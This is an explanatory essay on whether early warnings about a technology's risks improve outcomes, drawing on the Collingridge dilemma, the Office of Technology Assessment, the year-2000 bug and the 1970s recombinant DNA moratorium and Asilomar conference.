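# Does early recognition of a technology's risks change outcomes?

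## The assumption that foreseeing harm helps to prevent it

An early warning about a technology is a public, reasoned claim that it may cause a particular harm, made before that harm is widespread or proven. For example, before two large particle colliders started up, a few experts argued that the collisions might conceivably destroy the Earth and that somebody should check first. Most early warnings are less dramatic, but they share the assumption that a society will govern a technology better if it sees a harm coming than if it finds out afterwards. People who work on new technologies seldom argue for this assumption, because it sounds like common sense. In *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*, a look back at ten years of US nanotechnology policy, Roco, Harthorn and colleagues simply reported "widespread agreement" that it is better to address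 long-term safety and ethical issues early than to adjust after the fact.

The assumption is attractive partly because of cost. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer, in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describe early corrections as easy and cheap. Once developers and users have invested money in the technology, changing course is expensive and slow.

Foreseeing harm also appeals because some harms leave no time to respond once they appear. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, writes that rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and only then started to clean them up. That more or less worked, but Parson counts it as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the environment before the rules catch up. If an organism can spread by itself after escaping, regulating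 it afterwards might be too late.

None of this shows that the assumption is true. A warning might come so early that nobody can tell whether to believe it or how to act on it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known version of that doubt comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms, which Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it so as to avoid them. Collingridge's claim was that the two conditions rarely hold at the same time:

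1. The social effects of a technology depend on who uses it, how much, and what they arrange around it. Early on, none of this has happened yet, so nobody can predict the effects well enough to justify controlling the technology.
2. As the technology spreads, its effects become visible. Meanwhile other technologies, businesses and habits have come to depend on it, and to change it people must change those as well.
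3. So early control fails for lack of knowledge, and late control is slow and costly at best.

Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." His example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered its design or use, but could not have anticipated smog or leaded petrol. Today the problems are well known, but they are hard to fix because cities, jobs and fuel supplies depend on the car. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

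Collingridge called the late stage entrenchment. It is now more commonly called lock-in, the state in which investment, habits and interests make a technology hard to change. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* retells his account of electricity planning. Planners forecast generous growth in demand, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful. As a result, the forecast looks correct, and the alternatives (smaller plants, energy saving) look riskier than they are.

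Uncertainty can also work against a warning directly. Parson cites the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who studied natural resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much people can safely take. Political pressure tends to push people to take more when the limit is unclear. If this holds for technologies too, an early warning, which is uncertain almost by definition, is at a disadvantage even when the people in charge have heard it.

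Much of the later literature quotes the dilemma but leaves out Collingridge's remedy, as Genus and Stirling complain. He thought prediction hopeless and advised people to choose technologies that they could correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply, and if those mistakes do little damage and can be undone at small expense. In practice this means building many small units instead of a few huge ones, keeping fixed costs low, and keeping several options open. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his examples included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

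The remedy demotes early warnings. Someone who keeps a technology correctable does not need to know in advance which harm will turn up.

### Replies to the dilemma

Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable requires the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Correctability costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, since nobody expected the pollution. Under complete ignorance, there is also no reason to prefer a correctable path to any other.

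Croy answers this problem by arguing that ignorance is seldom complete. Forecasts for the electric car in 1990 could be far better than forecasts for the petrol car in 1908, because by then people knew a lot about cars. This seems right, and it means early warnings can still be useful, since they are usually partial knowledge of this kind. It also means that a warning's quality matters as well as its date.

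Parson takes the argument to the historical record. He agrees that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but thinks that regulators have managed it well in three kinds of case:

- **New technology, familiar harm.** A new engine or factory process still gives off known pollutants by known chemistry. Regulators can understand the risk without understanding everything about the machine.
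- **Precaution built into the system.** Nuclear power and civil aviation have few operators, skilled staff and layers of backup, and almost nobody opposes strict safety in principle.
- **Risks from research itself.** Funders can attach conditions or stop paying, and the scientists involved know each other.

Nuclear power is an awkward example for Collingridge, who saw it as the clearest case of his dilemma, because the people running this large, inflexible technology have mostly kept it safe. The only large commercial reactor failure in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, is projected to cause no deaths from radiation. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and perhaps 4,000 later through cancer. Parson compares these figures with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010. A few decades may be too short to judge a technology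 whose worst accidents are rare, and Parson regards radioactive waste and the diversion of material to weapons as unsolved problems.

The hard cases Parson lists matter as much as the successes. Regulators have struggled when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in a product already in wide use, because an established industry then has a strong incentive to dispute the science. They have also struggled when the harm depends on how people respond, as with social media, and when a single name covers many different activities, as with nanotechnology or synthetic biology. A rule for such a broad category can easily restrict the wrong activities. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research drew the boundaries clumsily, and researchers moved past them.

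A more radical reply is to stop looking for the right moment to intervene. In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann (2010) argues that people who treat the dilemma as a problem to solve mistakenly imagine the future as an object they can design. On his account, societies learn by trying something, watching what happens and adjusting. *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* (2019) makes a related argument about law, favouring judges over legislators where a technology's risk is obvious, because the parties to a case supply judges with information about the risk.

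Trial and error works well for harms that people can reverse, but it doesn't help when the first error leaves no chance to try again. So the disagreement between Nordmann and the advocates of foresight depends largely on how many technologies could cause such an error, and on whether anyone can recognise them beforehand.

### Institutions built on foresight

Anderson (2025) recounts in *Choosing Our Technological Futures* that American enthusiasm for science in the 1960s was accompanied by a growing worry about its side effects, which Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring*, had encouraged. This led to technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely social, economic and ethical effects as a guide to policy. Assessors had to forecast both how the technology would develop and how society would change in response.

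Congress acted on this assumption in 1972 when it created the Office of Technology Assessment to give legislators early indications of the probable good and bad effects of new technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. Admirers found them balanced and authoritative, while critics complained of bias and cost and said the studies took too long for the pace of legislation.

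The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995 (the office's own *The OTA Legacy*), after a new Republican majority cut its funding. The Senate Republican Policy Committee had argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Anderson adds that Republicans increasingly saw the office as an instrument of Democratic policy. Congress never repealed the law that created it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does some similar work. Members keep trying to revive the office. K. Sophie Will reported the latest bill in November 2026, in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*.

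The Congressional Research Service credits the office with helping to shape debate and law on energy, health care and the environment, but this does not show that any technology became safer. Parson is more critical of technology assessment in general, arguing that it has rarely informed collective decisions in advance and has drifted towards easier questions or turned into procedure. Assessors also had doubts, and in the 1970s some of them tried "retrospective" assessment. They took a familiar technology and asked whether a study using only the information available in its early days could have helped policymakers avoid the damage. In his 1973 address to the American Historical Association, the historian Lynn White Jr. questioned whether technology assessment was feasible at all.

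Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to postpone protective measures. Governments endorsed a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, for threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle lowers the amount of knowledge a government needs before it acts, but it does not reduce early ignorance about a technology's risks.

Anticipatory governance is the most recent of the three and makes the most modest claims about prediction. David Guston of Arizona State University gave the term its standard academic definition in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), which describes it as a broad capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He wants societies to build three abilities: foresight, which means considering several plausible futures without betting on any one of them; public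 engagement; and the integration of social scientists and other outside experts into research as it happens. In a contribution to the OECD chapter, Guston concedes that anticipatory governance does not resolve the Collingridge dilemma, but he presents it as the best hope of living with the dilemma. US nanotechnology programmes became its main testing ground.

### The worry about warning too early

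Some critics think early warnings do harm themselves. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized a form of argument he saw repeatedly in the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. It starts with a remote possibility ("if" people could live forever), tacitly treats it as fact, and ends with a duty that applies now ("then" anyone who doubts the research is complicit in deaths). His main complaint was that ethical concern is scarce, so directing it at incredible futures leaves less for technologies that are changing lives today.

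He acknowledges that not every conditional works this way. The claim that the Netherlands will be under water if warming continues led people to ask whether the trend would continue and what could stop it. So a warning can fairly be judged by whether it leads people to examine the evidence for its premise.

The second complaint is that warnings block useful things. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer acknowledge that early rules can close off options before anyone has explored them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces calls for new statutes and agencies from the printing press to generative AI, and describes them as reflexive. Anderson reports, and rejects, a market version of the complaint, which holds that studies of future impacts are superfluous because well-functioning markets weigh benefits and costs better than any research team. The critics' best evidence would be false alarms, meaning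 warnings that led to restrictions although the feared harm was later shown not to exist. Large collections of past warnings, such as the European Environment Agency's, are the place to check how common false alarms are.

A single case rarely shows whether foreseeing harm helped to prevent it. When people heed a warning and nothing bad happens, the danger may have been real and averted, or it may never have existed. Parson makes this point about the colliders and about early genetic engineering, which he lists among the successes while admitting that humanity may just have been lucky. Judging whether a warning helped therefore requires estimating what would have happened without it.

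### Seven cases

Seven technologies cover most of the situations in which the assumption could hold or fail. Two are older cases that people often cite as successes:

- **Recombinant DNA**, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, because in the 1970s the scientists doing the work stopped some of it themselves, before any known harm.
- **Ozone-destroying chemicals**, used in spray cans and refrigerators, because the warning arrived when the industry was already large and still ended in a treaty.

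Four are technologies that people flagged early:

- **Nanotechnology**, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, because governments paid for foresight on an unusual scale from near the start.
- **Synthetic DNA**, which companies make to order, because experts proposed a specific safeguard, the screening of orders, about two decades before any government required it.
- **Geoengineering**, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, because the argument over whether even to do the research began before any deployment.
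- **Recommender systems**, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a person sees, because warnings came before two decades of commercial growth.

The seventh does not exist yet:

- **Mirror bacteria**, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because here a warning has come while there is no product, no industry and nothing to lock in.

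## How to tell whether a warning changed anything

For a warning to reduce harm, someone with power has to hear it, find out whether it is true, agree to do something and then keep to the agreement. Even if all of this happens, the harm might have shrunk anyway. So for each of the seven cases, we need to know how far the response got and whether the same things would have happened without the warning.

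### From warning to outcome

There are six steps between a warning and a better outcome, and a warning can stop at any of them.

| Step | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People able to act discuss the warning in hearings, board papers or official letters | Headlines |
| Research or meetings | New money or studies aimed at the particular harm | Research already under way |
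| A rule or commitment | A dated text specifying who must do what | A statement of general principles |
| Compliance | Inspections, audits, production figures | Companies' assurances about themselves |
| A changed technology | Products or practices that differ from earlier ones, or from those elsewhere | New labels and forms |
| Reduced harm | Fewer deaths, less pollution or smaller losses than a reasonable forecast without action | Fewer complaints |

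Public attention to a warning is easy to mistake for an effect, because an issue can stay in the headlines for years without leading to hearings, bills or executive action. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that issues usually have to gather both headlines and organised advocates before they get that far.

Support also falls from one step to the next, as it did with the year-2000 bug. Older software stored only the last two digits of the year, so it could mistake 2000 for 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations. About 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were, and only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit. A warning with a 70% chance of getting past each of the six steps has only about a 12% chance of getting past all of them.

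### Four verdicts

- **Changed the technology or the harm.** The technology or the damage it does is different, and the difference would probably not have come, or would have come much later, without the warning.
- **Changed procedures only.** People follow new rules or fill in new forms because of the warning, but the technology and the harm are about what they would have been anyway.
- **Ignored.** People able to act knew of the warning and produced no rule, commitment or change in practice. A warning that leads to ten conferences and nothing else belongs here.
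- **Captured.** The response came to serve the interests of those it was meant to restrain, for instance because established companies shaped a rule that mainly keeps out rivals.

Whether a warning has changed anything can depend on when you check, because people can ignore a warning for years and then act on it. In *The Millennium Bug*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) recalls working at a British bank in 1986, when it was installing new accounting software. His boss pointed out that the package used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999. Senior managers replied that the board had approved the plan and it could not be changed. The boss resigned a few months later, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on the repair.

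The first verdict also doesn't show whether the change was for the better, because a warning about a technology can speed up its arrival. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was interested. The letter led to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) recounts that Germany never made a sustained effort of its own.

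### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe the world in which the warning never came. There are four main ways to estimate it, all of them imperfect.

If similar countries faced the same technology and only some acted on the warning, the difference in harm between them roughly measures what acting achieved. This comparison fails if the countries differ in other ways that affect harm. It also fails if one country's rule reduces harm elsewhere. For example, a manufacturer that redesigns a product for one strict country may sell the new version everywhere, and the rule then looks useless because countries without it seem just as safe.

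Comparing similar technologies or organisations can give a good sign that somebody has made a mistake, but it doesn't identify who until the results are known. Ross Anderson noticed that his local water company was spending about £30 million on the year-2000 bug, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about one per cent of that. He doubted that their systems were different enough to justify the gap.

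One way to tell whether a warning changed a decision is to trace the decision through documents, which can show what the people in charge knew, when they knew it and what reasons they gave. If a company decided to drop a product before the warning appeared, the warning did not cause the decision. Thomas gives an example where this method works. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients asking for certified systems, because otherwise the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts, and a flurry of repairs followed. The method depends on honest records, and officials often write down the reasons that sound best.

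Researchers can estimate a rule's effect by modelling the world without it. They use what they know about how the technology causes harm to calculate the damage that would have occurred, as atmospheric scientists have done for the ozone layer. The result depends heavily on their assumptions about how fast use would have grown and whether someone would have acted later anyway.

Few technologies let people test directly what would happen if they ignored a warning, but computers with the year 2000 bug did. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999. According to Thomas, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.

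### A worked example

Suppose scientists warn that a new solvent damages the kidneys. There is a 20% chance that they are right and a 50% chance that the government restricts the solvent. Restrictions would remove 60% of the harm, and the harm, if real, would cost $20 billion. The harm that the warning can be expected to avoid is:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $20 billion = $1.2 billion

Restrictions cost $1 billion, and if the solvent is harmless, that money buys nothing. The expected waste is:

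0.8 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $400 million

The warning is worth having, even after subtracting another $100 million because restrictions also cost $1 billion if the scientists are right. The table shows the effect of cutting any one of the three percentages to a tenth of its value.

| | Expected harm avoided | Expected waste if the warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $1,200 million | $400 million |
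| Warning only 2% likely to be right | $120 million | $490 million |
| Response only 5% likely | $120 million | $40 million |
| Response removes only 6% of the harm | $120 million | $400 million |

Because the figures are multiplied together, a single step with a value of one tenth cuts the benefit by nine tenths, however strong the other steps are. The amount of money wasted depends on which step is weak. If the government probably won't respond, the expected cost is low. If it responds with a rule that barely reduces the harm, as when a warning "changed procedures only", society pays the full cost of the rule for a tenth of the benefit.

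In this calculation, the government is equally likely to act on a true warning and a false one. Research can help the government tell the two apart, which is the main reason to count research as a separate step. If two years of testing made a response likely for a real danger and unlikely for an imaginary one, the expected benefit would rise and the waste would fall.

A large enough possible harm can outweigh every other consideration. If the solvent could do $2 trillion of damage, even a 2% chance that the warning is right would justify restrictions many times over. This is a fair argument for precaution, but it also rewards anyone who exaggerates the harm. *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* criticises a shift from asking how probable a danger is to asking what is possible, using responses to terrorism and the year-2000 bug as examples.

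### Ways to get the answer wrong

A researcher who collects disasters and looks back will often find that somebody gave a warning. These cases can't establish that warnings are usually right and usually ignored, because they leave out mistaken warnings and those that people heeded in time. Published collections of warnings can have the same problem.

Hindsight is a separate trap. Once people know how a story ended, the ending seems obvious, so the fair test of a warning is what people wrote down beforehand. In July 1998 Ross Anderson gave Cambridge University his odds on the year-2000 bug:

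- 5% for serious disruption at national level
- 15% for lesser but significant disruption
- 60% for disruption caused indirectly by business failures overseas
- 20% for no measurable damage to the economy

By December 1999 he had seen the university's own survey, in which none of the bugs found would have had a serious effect even if ignored until January, and he published a paper giving reasons not to panic. A 5% forecast of disaster is consistent with a quiet new year. The quiet new year counts more against Edward Yardeni's *Y2K Book* (1998), which described a possible worldwide recession, starting in January 2000 and lasting at least a year, that could be as bad as that of 1973–74, because no such recession began.

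People can also easily credit a warning for a change that the market caused. Suppose the solvent's maker withdraws it two years after the scientists speak up. If a rival had meanwhile brought out something cheaper, the maker would have withdrawn the solvent anyway. The year-2000 repairs raise a milder version of this problem, because some firms would have replaced their old computers eventually. The US Commerce Department thought that part of the spending might simply have brought purchases forward, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

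### The prevention paradox and the year-2000 bug

The hardest trap is the prevention paradox, in which a warning looks like a false alarm because people heeded it and prevented the harm. Arthur (2000) invented a parable about this in *The last word on Y2K*. A German town hears a rumour that the year 1000 will bring rats, and hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the town's leaders demand to know why they paid.

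It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a warning for an outcome that would have happened anyway. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that officials could always credit their own repairs for the absence of serious trouble.

Governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $500 billion on the year-2000 bug, by Thomas's poorly supported estimate, and about $100 billion of that was in the United States. Very little went wrong in January 2000. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that 80% of the failures were insignificant and 4% caused significant interruptions. In one of the few serious failures, software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

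The natural way to find out whether the money was necessary is to look at countries that spent less.

| Country | Preparation | Examples of failures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Started early; spent about $195 per telephone line in 1999 | Late Medicare payments; a faulty repair that stopped the processing of satellite intelligence for two and a half hours |
| Italy | Had no national coordinator until late 1998; spent about $97 per line in 1999 | Court computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a century |
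| Russia | Still had reactor monitoring systems needing repair in spring 1999 | The Kremlin press office could not send e-mail |
| South Korea | Ross Anderson found firms doing nothing while British counterparts spent heavily | Heating failure in about 900 flats; 170 court summonses dated 1900 |

Y2K spending per telephone line is a crude way to adjust for how many computers a country has. On a similar index, the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) found that spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and saw no significant difference in outcomes between early and late starters. But the failure counts are unreliable, because companies had no reason to publicise mistakes they had already fixed, and 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though news services had reported some there.

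Quiggin, an economist who had argued publicly in 1999 that the Y2K problem was overblown, concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired only the few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed. Small businesses and schools that had done little mostly reopened without trouble. He also argues that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999, because many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year and no critical system had failed. He says managers overspent because they risked lawsuits if they skipped repairs and risked nothing by spending too much.

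Defenders answer that Italy and Russia were not really unprepared. Umpleby explains that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and key firms without anyone telling the government. When the new coordinator started calling the utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." In Russia, American and European organisations helped local engineers repair essential equipment. Latecomers everywhere also benefited from tools that early starters had paid for, which cut the price of repairing business software from one or two dollars a line in 1996 to a few cents. This is an exception to the rule that early correction is cheap, although writing four-digit years from the start would have cost even less.

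If Italy could rely on other people's repairs, Quiggin replies, why didn't Australia do the same? The best answer is that somebody had to make the repairs first, and the countries that depended most on computers had the most to lose by waiting. But that answer justifies early work on critical systems much better than it justifies checking microwave ovens.

The two sides are partly talking about different bugs. Tests with clocks set forward showed that the danger in ordinary software was real. The frightening stories about chips buried in lifts and power stations were mostly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem still judged the spending justified, given what its members knew in 1998, but it had also wrongly expected the worst effects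 to occur abroad. Thomas, who ran the accountancy firm Deloitte's year-2000 work and so had an interest in the matter, accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat somewhat.

So the warning changed the technology, but at a higher price than necessary. How much higher is unclear. The market research firm IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion, Chris Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. That is a little over a fifth of IDC's estimate of worldwide spending. The head of New Zealand's year-2000 commission rejected the figure because IDC had relied on countries like Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on computers.

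Researchers could have better tested whether Y2K repairs made a difference by comparing schools or small firms in the same country, some of which had made repairs and some of which had not, while the records were still fresh. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and published a 17-page report with no analysis of costs and benefits. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin finds in *Y2K* that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

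## Recombinant DNA: scientists who halted their own experiments

Scientists usually make recombinant DNA so that a fast-growing bacterium will copy a gene from another organism or make the protein the gene codes for. People who believe in early warning often cite this technology as an example because the researchers themselves were the first to worry about it.

### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

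In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was working out how to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in animals, to bacterial DNA. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the result into *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

Mertz described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, wanted the experiment stopped at once and contacted Berg to say so (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Pollack feared that a gut bacterium carrying a cancer gene might spread through the population. Mertz dropped the project. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but the colleagues he consulted mostly agreed with Pollack. Berg published the joined molecule in 1972 and did not put it into bacteria.

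Pollack was well placed to object because he understood the technique and his career did not depend on it. In an interview quoted in Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), he admitted that if he had been using it himself, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. Berg similarly noticed that others readily saw risks in everyone's experiments except their own.

At first the technique was so laborious that few laboratories could have copied it. Then Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis found that a bacterial enzyme cuts DNA in a way that leaves "sticky ends", which rejoin by themselves (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Berg later said that a high-school class could have done the new version.

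In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used recombinant DNA methods to move antibiotic-resistance genes. Some of the audience immediately pointed out the hazards. The next morning attendees voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem and, by a smaller majority, to publish the letter.

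### The 1974 moratorium

The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called for a moratorium, or temporary halt, on two types of experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
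- linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The nearest precedent Time's *Doomsday* could find was from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Berg's group went further by asking scientists to stop the research itself.

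Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but they all seem to have observed it. That is impressive for a request with no penalties, though it was also easy to follow, because the signatories had kept the list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and the international meeting took place only seven months later.

### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 scientists and 16 journalists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the experiments could resume and how. Scientists' fears went well beyond cancer. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss worried that if E. coli able to digest cellulose settled in the gut, it would destroy the roughage in people's food and might increase bowel disease.

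Nobody had much data, and most of the participants were molecular biologists who knew little about infectious disease. By the last evening they had not agreed on anything. Then a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what could happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone. Berg recalled that several listeners "blanched", and he thought the talks that evening changed the outcome.

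The organisers had planned not to hold a vote because they expected to lose. Sydney Brenner, an organiser himself, asked for one anyway, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the draft. They included Cohen and Watson, who had changed his mind since signing the letter. Cohen later called the meeting a sort of witch hunt in which people were afraid to speak, so the vote may have exaggerated how much the participants agreed.

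*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. It recommended that the safeguards start strict and change as people learned more, and that a few experiments wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with genes for toxins.

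### Physical and biological containment

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They relied on two kinds of protection. Physical containment keeps an organism inside the laboratory, and biological containment means using an organism that would die if it got out. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of both, which the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes:

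| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | A few more precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the deadliest known microbes |
| EK1 | K-12, the ordinary laboratory strain of E. coli, which is unlikely to settle in the gut |
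| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

Scientists who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing it, and other federal agencies soon required the same of researchers they funded. The guidelines were not law, so private companies did not have to follow them.

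Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, gives a less flattering account of scientists' self-governance. He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". The goodwill of 1974 had weakened within about two years and might have run out if a funder had not stepped in.

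### How the rules loosened

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revising within six months. But the NIH had not written in any procedure for changing them, and critics were using public hearings and lawsuits to contest every step, so they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. The revised version took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments and included a way to make further changes. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists what followed:

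- **January 1980:** lower physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies.
- **November 1980:** lower containment more widely, and less paperwork.
- **July 1981:** an exemption for research with K-12.
- **April 1982:** a further revision, after a fight over whether to keep the rules compulsory at all.

David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, proposed in 1981 to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. They are still mandatory for those institutions, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

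These rules mostly didn't close off options, as critics often say early regulation does, because within about five years the committee had removed restrictions that turned out to be unnecessary. Collingridge's advice to prefer choices that can be corrected seems to work for regulations too.

### Grace's test

Katja Grace wrote her 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from AI and wanted to know whether the popular story of Asilomar was true. She interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church, and considered separately whether people did what the scientists asked and whether this made anyone safer.

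Grace found that scientists universally observed the moratorium and widely followed the guidelines, and that companies apparently always followed them, though they were not required to. Berg thought companies were more careful than almost any academic laboratory. Their plants were among people's homes, and he expected that neighbours would have picketed a firm that ignored the rules, while safe buildings were also cheap insurance for a business.

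But much of this evidence consists of the organisers' own recollections. In 1982 Johnson wrote only that "most" industries had decided to comply. Yi points to a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. The laboratory was academic and bound by the guidelines, so the breach fits Berg's view of who was careful, but it also shows that scientists were less obedient when a valuable discovery was at stake.

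The feared hazards proved almost nonexistent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. It is less clear whether they should have known this in 1975. The Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis had argued in 1974 that DNA moves between organisms in nature all the time, so any combination that could thrive in the wild would already be common there. He was largely right, but nobody could prove it yet. Berg recalled that most of his committee thought the risk was small or nil, but that none of them would say it was zero.

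Grace also looked for signs that the participants had been preparing for distant dangers, and found almost none. Baltimore told her that they hadn't spent much time on anything more than five years away, because current experiments kept them busy. So Asilomar is evidence that scientists can respond to a risk from experiments they are about to run, but it is weak evidence of whether they would respond to a risk decades away.

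### Would the precautions have worked?

Since no dangerous organism appeared, Grace used a hypothetical one. In her example, organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and strict procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half of the stomach aches. But if it destroys civilisation the first time it escapes, they delay the disaster by only about a month.

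At one escape a month, the average wait for the first is one month, and halving the rate extends it to two. To extend it to a hundred years, the precautions would have to cut escapes 1,200-fold. The earlier solvent example was different because kidney damage adds up patient by patient, so a rule that removes 60% of it is well worth having.

Berg and colleagues had conceded in 1975 that physical containment could reduce the spread of organisms but not eliminate it. They were counting on weakened bacteria to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". Protection against the worst case therefore depended mainly on those bacteria, which were less disabled than people believed.

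The usual way to weaken E. coli was to delete a gene it needs to make an essential nutrient, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. Church told Grace that this method was flawed because ordinary E. coli in sewers and intestines still make the nutrient and release it when they burst, and the disabled bacteria can live on it. When Church and his colleagues tested this, the disabled strains survived.

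Grace concludes that the precautions would have helped somewhat, but leaves open whether they would have made much difference to an extreme risk. She also doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field on suspicion of danger alone, because many disliked any limit on research and wanted to keep the government out.

### What the meeting left out

Baltimore announced at the opening session that the meeting would not discuss genetic engineering of people or military uses. He thought these subjects were too bound up with values and politics and would muddle the technical discussion. Berg later said the scientists felt they had no control over germ warfare.

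The most serious omission was weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to engineer biological weapons. One of Asilomar's own working groups had warned that military use might be the greatest hazard, and had urged a treaty to forbid it. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban to the guidelines but declined, reasoning that the 1972 convention against biological weapons already covered it. A rule attached to American research grants would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, but the scientists who drew up the safety rules still set aside the risk of deliberate misuse to concentrate on accidents, which never happened.

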